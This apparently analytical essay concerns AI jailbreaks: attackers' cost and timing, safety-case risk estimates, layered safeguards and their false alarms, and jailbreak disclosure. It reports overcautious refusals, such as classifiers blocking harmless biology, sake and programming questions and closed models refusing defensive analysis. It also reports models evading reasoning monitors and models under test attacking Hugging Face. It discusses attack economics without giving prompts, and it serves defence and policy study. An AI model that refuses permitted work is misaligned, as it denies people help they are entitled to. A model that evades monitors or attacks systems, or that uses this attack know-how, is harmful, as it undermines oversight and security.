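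Waiting has a cost, because the jailbreak may stop working in the meantime. The essay supposes that the chance it still works halves every h months. It also supposes that the jailbreak's value rises by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes d months. The expected value of waiting w months, compared with a value of 1 for using the jailbreak today, is then:

expected value = 2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/d)

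The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Their product is highest after a wait of about 1.44h − d months. If 1.44h − d is negative, the attacker gains most by using the jailbreak immediately.

For d, the essay uses 4.3 months, the recent doubling time in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The formula then gives these results:

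| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | The same |
| 6 months | About 4 months | 22% higher |
| 12 months | About 13 months | 90% higher |

Waiting helps an attacker only if the half-life is longer than about three months. For software flaws that nobody has reported, known as zero-days, the essay cites an estimate that half survive for about five years. With that half-life, the best wait under the formula is almost seven years, which assumes that capabilities double 19 times in that period. Few attackers would count on that, so the formula is more useful for showing which conditions favour waiting than for predicting how long anyone will wait.

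The essay acknowledges that its argument depends on attackers being strategic and on developers strengthening their safeguards when they discover new attacks. If a developer leaves known weaknesses open, an attacker loses little by using a jailbreak now. The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak at only one time, but an attacker who can use it without the developer noticing might do so both today and next year. The formula also leaves out impatience. A terrorist group may want to attack this year, and a criminal may need money now.

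The argument is most plausible for well-funded groups that already manage collections of software flaws in this way. The essay describes it as reasonably likely that some are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. Gleave also expects strong jailbreaks for the best-defended models to become valuable, much like zero-days.

If groups are saving jailbreaks for later use, public tests and records of past misuse mostly cover the attacks that people were willing to reveal. A developer that based its threat model on this evidence would give too little weight to skilled attackers. The error would grow as models improved, because each new release would give somebody a better reason to use a saved jailbreak.

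### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

The most detailed published method for connecting attack effort with risk is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant will add no more than a chosen amount of expected harm.

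The developer first pays a group of people, called a red team, to attack its safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the route an attacker would take. Each red team member then tries to get useful answers to as many of them as possible. The developer scores the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each person that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

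Account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer measures their effect separately. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use.

The developer then needs to know whether the extra time would discourage real attackers. It asks threat experts how many people attempt this kind of attack each year, how much damage a success would cause and how long people are willing to keep working. It also estimates how the chance of success grows with the time someone spends. The risk is then:

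risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers everyone who makes an attempt, including those who give up early. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the protected one. The developer treats safeguards as a delay. If a person needs 100 answers to reach a certain chance of success, the developer takes the original time to reach it and adds the time needed to get those answers past the safeguards.

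As an invented example, suppose 100 novices attempt an attack each year. To reach a 10% chance of success, a novice needs 20 weeks with an unprotected model, 50 weeks with a safeguarded one, and 60 weeks with no model. Twenty of the novices keep going for at least 20 weeks, two for at least 50, and one for at least 60. For simplicity, assume that those who last long enough have exactly a 10% chance and the rest have none.

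| | Weeks needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Protected model | 50 | 2 | 0.2 |

Releasing the model would add 1.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. Anyone willing to spend the extra 30 weeks could get past the safeguards, but few novices would spend that long.

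This method accounts for reuse better than a single test before release. The red team keeps working after release, and it can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If a jailbreak becomes public, the red team needs less time, the curve moves and the estimated risk rises. The developer commits to bringing the risk back down within a month, by restricting access to the model if necessary.

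To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to finish their projects. The researchers acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The method would therefore work better against long weapons projects than against cyberattacks that a model can carry out in an afternoon.

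Some other assumptions could make the risk look too low. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to attack, though a widely publicised one might. The safety case also covers only novices, and the developer has to show separately that the model wouldn't add much risk through anyone else. If the $100 and $10,000 groups in the earlier example were novices, the method would cover 99.98% of the attackers but leave out 57% of the harm.

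A safety case could succeed partly because a competitor's safeguards are bad, since the developer compares its model with a world in which that model doesn't exist but other companies' models do. A rival's weak product can also make a developer's model look safer on the severity scale for jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is still better than a figure for hours or dollars alone, because it requires the developer to state who would attack and how long they would persist, and others can then dispute those estimates. The number of attempts and people's willingness to continue are probably the hardest to check, since both rely on the judgement of experts who have very few past cases to learn from.

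### Safeguard levels for different attackers

GovAI's 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a less numerical approach. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all of a deployment's protections, including access controls and monitoring after release. Evaluators could then judge whether the protections are adequate against a particular type of attacker. The protections might be adequate against a novice working alone but not against a team of experts.

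These levels would suit the expected-harm calculation because they would show which groups a set of safeguards is likely to stop. They would also avoid the false precision of a dollar figure. But a combined level could hide an important weakness if strong filters offset poor account checks in the score. The levels are still a sketch, and GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself.

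The report also makes seven recommendations that developers could follow now:

- publish results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often safeguards block harmless requests
- report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do
- assess each major way of offering the model separately
- specify how safeguards will become stronger as the model's biological abilities grow
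- report how new findings change the assessment
- introduce special access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable
- add other oversight wherever those researchers get a less restricted model

It is important to assess each way a model is offered because attackers can switch between one company's products as well as between companies. A developer may sell the same model through its own website and through another company's cloud service, with different safeguards on each. Testing only the better-protected version would then overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

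### How company policies and the EU code treat attacker effort

Developers' safety policies are clearer about who might misuse a model than about how much effort the safeguards must withstand. Anterola and colleagues compared the capability thresholds at which three companies require stronger protections. For biological weapons, and in some cases chemical ones, the thresholds refer to these groups:

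| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources |
| OpenAI | Novices | Experts, or a model that can do the work without people |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | None published |

The companies agree much less about hacking. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is closer to the calculation above. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had no threshold for hacking.

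The companies have separate standards for how well their safeguards must work. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The word "persistent" implies more than a single prompt, but by itself it could mean an afternoon's work or a month's. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy paired this test with a requirement to protect the model's weights from thieves who don't work for a state.

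Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic concedes that it probably can't make its models highly robust against misuse by states without help from others. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 calls for a compelling argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard concerns the likelihood of harm, so a developer could use an expected-harm calculation to meet it.

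OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a highly capable model. OpenAI judges whether it has done so using threat models that account for its safeguards. A commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

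Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm or, if it is, that specific protections control the risk. The effort an attack takes matters only for the second argument.

The EU's code of practice offers developers a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety rules apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. It does not define how much pressure safeguards must withstand.

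The code includes most parts of an expected-harm calculation. Companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They should consider possible sources of risk, including how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. When companies measure what a model can do, they must use methods at least as good as those of the attackers in their threat scenarios. They must also leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the protections.

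The code quantifies attackers' resources only for theft of the model itself. It requires companies to plan for such theft by outside attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

The code exempts a model from its rules on theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense because a thief could use the downloadable model instead. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, but the code doesn't exempt such models from its rules on misuse safeguards. That seems wise, because most people find a hosted model easier to use than a large downloaded one, and an exemption would let one poorly protected release lower the standard for every less capable model.

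The definition of a thief could still serve as a template for defining people who misuse language models. A code that specified the skill, time and money of people who might try a jailbreak would give companies a common standard for their red teams. It would probably need several definitions, because a safeguard that holds against a novice with $100 may fail against a group with $1 million.

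## Which defences raise the cost of attack, and who pays for them?

Safety classifiers have the strongest published evidence of any defence on a hosted model. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a classifier system and found no universal jailbreak. Refusal training has also improved a lot, but there is less evidence for account bans and for monitoring a model's reasoning. Because attackers are rare among users, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. This mostly affects biologists, security staff and programmers.

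| Layer | What it costs an attacker | What it costs everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | More attempts or more skill for each harmful answer | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Getting past a separate system as well as the model | False alarms and computing |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | A greater chance that someone notices the attack | Computing |
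| Pattern detection across accounts | Failed attempts add up | Stored conversations |
| Bans | Money and delay for each new account | Mistaken bans |
| Quick repair | A shorter life for each jailbreak | Staff time and sometimes new false alarms |
| Vetted access | Having to prove identity and a legitimate purpose | Paperwork, and exclusion of people who can't qualify |

### Refusal training

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per harmful answer on Astra and between two and three on Sol. For the most severe biological requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates of 98.2% for Astra and 10.3% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without classifiers, so they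 measure only the models' own refusals.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI used prompts that other AI models had written to break its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages.

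SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio noted in its test of Sol that the answers a model does give vary a lot in risk, so Astra's answers to the 17% of requests it didn't refuse are not all dangerous.

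Under a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use cyber requests. If OpenAI identifies the right accounts, this shifts some of the burden from other users to suspicious ones.

### Classifiers

Early classifiers needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

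A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less compute. A linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every conversation while the model is writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and answer together. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the answer.

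The probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already calculated. In an example with open-weight models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Testers attacked four versions of the system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a serious flaw if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

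| System | Computing, compared with the older system | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

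On the older system, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one on the second system, after 100 hours. The only serious flaw in the final system took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

These numbers are too small to prove that the final system is the hardest to break. If it were as weak as the older system, testers would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers in the main programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

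The trial provides stronger evidence that classifiers have become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the older system's rate was only 0.073% in their own comparison, so most of the drop doesn't come from the new design.

OpenAI uses a similar combination. When a classifier monitoring Astra's internal activity detects a possible problem in a higher-risk setting, the system pauses while a separate check tests whether the answer is harmful.

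### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have another system monitor it. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI chose this monitoring as the best single layer of defence. He finds it hard to stop a model from mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, even when his team can jailbreak the model. A monitor may therefore still catch an attack that gets past the model's refusals.

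This is mainly a judgement based on experience. Neither Gleave nor the developers say how many hours or dollars reasoning monitoring adds to an attack. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning in real time, but that system is meant to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself, so it provides little direct evidence about misuse.

Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is also unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

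### Pattern detection and bans

A long project requires many answers, and failed attempts along the way can expose the attacker. An attacker who needs 50 answers and has an 80% chance of success on each attempt would trigger about 12 blocks before getting them all. OpenAI relies on this difficulty in biology, where it expects attackers to need repeated, specific help, so it worries less about a single answer that gets through.

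OpenAI's response to a suspicious account can range from extra monitoring to a ban. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. Anthropic also removes users who keep trying to jailbreak its models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

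Gleave considers bans weak for now because replacing an account is cheap. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring identification. Suppose the provider bans an account after 100 suspicious requests, and the banned user loses a $50 deposit. A search that takes 60,000 requests, like the first stage of FAR.AI's test, would then use up 600 accounts and cost $30,000 in deposits. But somebody who copied a working jailbreak from a forum might lose one deposit or none. Bans and deposits therefore raise the discovery cost much more than the reuse cost.

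### Quick repair after a report

Fixing jailbreaks complements bans because it makes a shared jailbreak useless to people who would have copied it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and OpenAI has a 24-hour programme for investigating and fixing jailbreaks.

Developers also pay people to report jailbreaks. By May 2025, Anthropic's reward programme had uncovered one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed. The researcher who found it received $25,000. Rewards also raise the cost of attack, because anyone who uses or sells a jailbreak gives up the chance to be paid for reporting it.

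A repair has to keep working when the developer releases a new model. OpenAI retested Astra with cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has added defences against them. Part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a data-centre GPU. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

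Repairs can also cause false alarms for honest users, as Anthropic's fix for the Amazon bypass did.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- harmful requests caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for every harmful one, although it classifies 99% of each kind correctly. If only ten of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would block about 1,010 harmless requests for every harmful one. This is the base-rate problem, in which most positive results are wrong because the thing being tested for is rare.

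False alarms also make human review more time-consuming. Checking all 10,098 flagged requests would take more than 840 hours at five minutes each. Banning everyone who triggered an alarm would be worse, since about 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose the system sends flagged requests to a slower classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the two classifiers would catch 94 harmful requests and block 500 harmless ones, or about five for each catch. Compared with the first classifier alone, the system would miss five more attacks but block about 9,500 fewer harmless requests.

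The final system in the trial by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Nobody knows how many of those were harmful. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, as in the example, at least 400 of the 500 flagged would be false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the blocked request. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so the user usually gets a worse answer rather than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, but Fable 5's safeguards interrupt a much larger share of ordinary use.

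### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms are spread unevenly across users, which an average rate doesn't show. A virologist may see them many times a day, while someone who uses a model to plan holidays may never see one.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The update mostly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

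Drawing a better line in biology is hard because dangerous and useful work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. But some blocks had nothing to do with danger. Gleave says Fable 5 switched him to a weaker model when he asked how sake is fermented.

Security staff have a similar problem, because testing a system's defences involves many of the same steps as attacking it. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Such friction can have serious consequences in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Gleave, investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help with the defensive analysis.

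Safeguards also disrupt ordinary programmers' work. *False Positives*, a trade press article, describes developers' complaints that Fable 5 switched to an older model when they asked it to look for unused lines of code. People who work close to the hardware, in languages such as C and Rust, seem to have had the most trouble. Words common in such code, such as "unsafe" and "hook", could trigger a block.

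Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against its use in developing other leading models, so some AI researchers initially could not see what was affecting their work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and said it would make the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Visible safeguards are fairer to honest users, who can at least report mistakes or use another tool.

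### Vetted access

Vetted access lets a developer block a request from the public but allow it from a security team that has proved its identity. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict that work to people it knows are legitimate.

In the invented example, suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from professionals who then get vetted access. The classifier would still catch 99 attacks if none of the attackers qualified for access, but false alarms would fall to 3,999, or about 40 for each attack caught.

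OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, while the vetted version, Daybreak Blue, completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% with ordinary access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue.

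Even the version of Astra for vetted users fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests. OpenAI also keeps monitoring these users and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, since a criminal would gain much more from stealing a vetted account than an ordinary one.

Anthropic has similar programmes for security and the life sciences. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can use Anthropic's most capable model for both. Biologists waited longer than the public for access to models at this level. When Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a life sciences access programme, it still limited other researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models.

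The main fairness problem is that developers decide who counts as a legitimate user. OpenAI initially gave only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Individuals can apply to verify their identity, but OpenAI is widening access in stages and restricting it in countries it considers high-risk. A large bank can probably prove its purpose more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a small hospital in one of those countries, even though attackers may target the hospital because its defences are weak.

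Vetting also requires people to give up some privacy, as does searching for patterns across requests. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect abuse that no single request would reveal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that a White House order on sharing new models with the government also includes a 30-day period, and warns that safety monitoring and possible government access are now close together. The order concerns access to models, not customers' conversations, so the match is not evidence that the government sees this data. But a company that handles medical or legal records may reasonably worry about any copy it doesn't control.

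A deposit like the one Gleave suggests would protect privacy better than an identity check, but it would be hardest on users with little money. It also couldn't replace vetting for the most sensitive work, because a deposit doesn't show why somebody wants the model's help.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Defences this costly would be easier to justify if all leading developers had to meet the same standard. In July 2026, FAR.AI proposed one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists common types of jailbreak and ways to combine them. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these types can reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

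FAR.AI calls this a floor because developers can meet it with methods that others have described publicly and already use in their products. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends several: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently, and training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over a user's. It also advises developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, since these often work better than single techniques.

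Passing the standard does not certify that a model is safe, because the standard covers only mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks and leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A failure is more informative, because it means people can break the model with techniques that its competitors already resist. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It seems suitable for both, as long as officials don't treat a pass as proof of safety. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

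The standard measures resistance to attack, so a developer could do well on the tests by blocking far too much. A buyer would also need to know how many harmless requests the model refuses.

FAR.AI may also underestimate how hard the standard is to meet. It describes its recommendations as a low-cost way to meet the standard, but says that the strongest safeguards in its test took more than a year to develop. A developer that starts now can copy published designs, but still has to train classifiers for its own model and reduce their false alarms.

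### When blocking cheap attacks first pays off

Blocking cheap attacks first is usually worthwhile, because many people can use them and the defences already exist. It also hinders skilled attackers. FAR.AI's expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as its random search, so fixing those weaknesses would also remove some of the expert's best options.

Filters are most useful when an attack looks unlike anything an honest user would send, because the developer can then block it with few false alarms. They are much less useful when attackers only have to lie about their purpose. Claiming a research purpose made models much more compliant in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but a filter that blocked everyone who mentioned research would mostly stop researchers. Limiting access to vetted users is a better defence against this attack than a stricter filter, at least for the most dangerous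 information.

Blocking cheap attacks can make a developer overconfident if it judges its safeguards by the number of attempts they block. That number may jump after the developer blocks a popular jailbreak, but it leaves out attacks that go unnoticed. A fall in detected successes is also ambiguous, because attackers may have given up, moved to another company's model or found an attack that the monitors miss.

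Developers may also overestimate the protection they get from adding layers. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through only one attack in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail on the same attacks. Gleave warns that layers which read the same internal activity may fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes were more independent between their probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, so a probe can still be a useful addition. To measure the layers' combined protection, a developer has to test the whole system with attacks that none of the layers were trained to stop.

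## Should findings about cheap attacks be published?

For a hosted model, it is usually best to report a cheap attack privately, give the developer a short deadline to fix it, and then publish a description of the technique. A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded, but researchers can still publish how cheap and serious the attack is and leave out the method. Responsible reporting is rarely easy, because most leading companies have no proper channel for jailbreaks, and the two that pay for reports of biological jailbreaks require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements.

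### How long a cheap attack stays secret

Publishing a prompt-only attack may give it to thousands of people who could copy it but would never have found it. On the other hand, if one researcher found the attack in an afternoon, someone else may too, so secrecy may not protect anyone for long.

Suppose the chance that somebody else finds an attack is p in any month. The chance that nobody else has found it after m months is (1 − p)^m. If p is 50%, as it might be for a very cheap attack, the chance that it is still secret after three months is only 12.5%. If p is 2%, the chance is 94%.

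Software flaws provide the best data on rediscovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, calculated that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had more than one discoverer, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. AI seems to be raising the rate. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, from October 2026, reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Another firm, Wiz, discovered the same flaw independently.

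In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that flaws are rediscovered more often as models improve. From January 2027, the company will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both.

Jailbreaks may be even harder to keep secret, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not just the one a researcher is withholding. FAR.AI's random search found so many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 that withholding one would hardly protect that model. It found none for Claude Fable 5, so one would be much more useful to an attacker, and a researcher who found one would have more reason to withhold it until Anthropic had repaired the model.

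When flaws are this common, fixing one may not help much either. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of conference slides, makes this point about software. A report about a weak model is more useful if it describes a family of techniques rather than a single prompt.

Rediscovery is a better argument for fast repairs than for immediate publication. Suppose five other people find a jailbreak during a two-month delay, while publication would have given it to 5,000. The delay still kept the jailbreak from 4,995 people. That benefit disappears if one of the five posts it online, which is a good reason to keep the delay short.

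### What to publish and when

| Option | What attackers learn | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | A working attack | Everything, at the same time as attackers |
| Publication after a repair | A technique that may still work if reworded, or on other models | The developer learns first and the public later |
| Cost and severity only | Which models are weak | Enough to compare products, but not to repair them |
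| Private reporting only | Nothing, unless somebody leaks or rediscovers the attack | Only the developer learns of it |

A researcher can combine these options. For a hosted model, they could send the developer the method immediately, publish the cost and severity if the developer is slow to act, and describe the technique once a repair works. Publishing everything immediately is hard to justify unless the attack is already circulating widely.

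Publishing only an attack's cost and severity helps attackers a little, because it shows them which product to try. But an attacker with a cheap toolkit could learn that within a day without the publication, while a hospital choosing a chatbot could not. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the claim, so they may have to decide whether to believe the researcher or the developer.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, is an example of delayed disclosure. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks much like software security flaws. It generally tells the developer first and goes public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may hold back some of its attack strings to check whether a repair fixed the broader problem or only blocked the reported wording.

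Waiting for a fix before publishing doesn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In such cases, Transluce may withhold dangerous details that would mainly help attackers. A private report can still help, because companies that host the model can add a classifier and the developer can improve the next version. If the developer doesn't fix the weakness, it may carry over to the next version, as when a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

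For many open-weight models, hiding an ordinary jailbreak does little good, since anyone can download a copy with its refusals already removed. Withholding the method matters more if it also works on hosted models, or if it easily restores dangerous knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

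SpaceXAI's bounty rules list an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. The company may have fixed the weakness without saying so, but researchers who hear nothing back can't tell whether publishing is safe.

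The paid programmes strictly limit what participants can disclose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, but it still requires a non-disclosure agreement. The non-disclosure terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

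These agreements may prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the terms unclear on this point. Preventing such warnings is probably the agreements' most harmful effect, since a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they agree on the timing with the company.

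Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria that researchers can't see. FAR.AI has tested models for several companies and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Both men find jailbreaks as part of their work and would benefit from better terms, but the companies' own rules support much of their account. They go too far in saying that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic promised to reply to successful submissions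 within seven days when it announced such a form in May 2025, but did not mention payment.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same weakness. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

Anonymity can matter to researchers because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, and their legal protection is patchy. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none protects security researchers who use AI in their work.

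### Why companies prefer other channels or secrecy

Google encourages people to report jailbreaks but doesn't pay for them. It told researchers that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The company wants the programme to focus on security flaws and abuse, such as attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data.

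Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* gives a more practical reason. When users report harmful content through the product itself, it automatically records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

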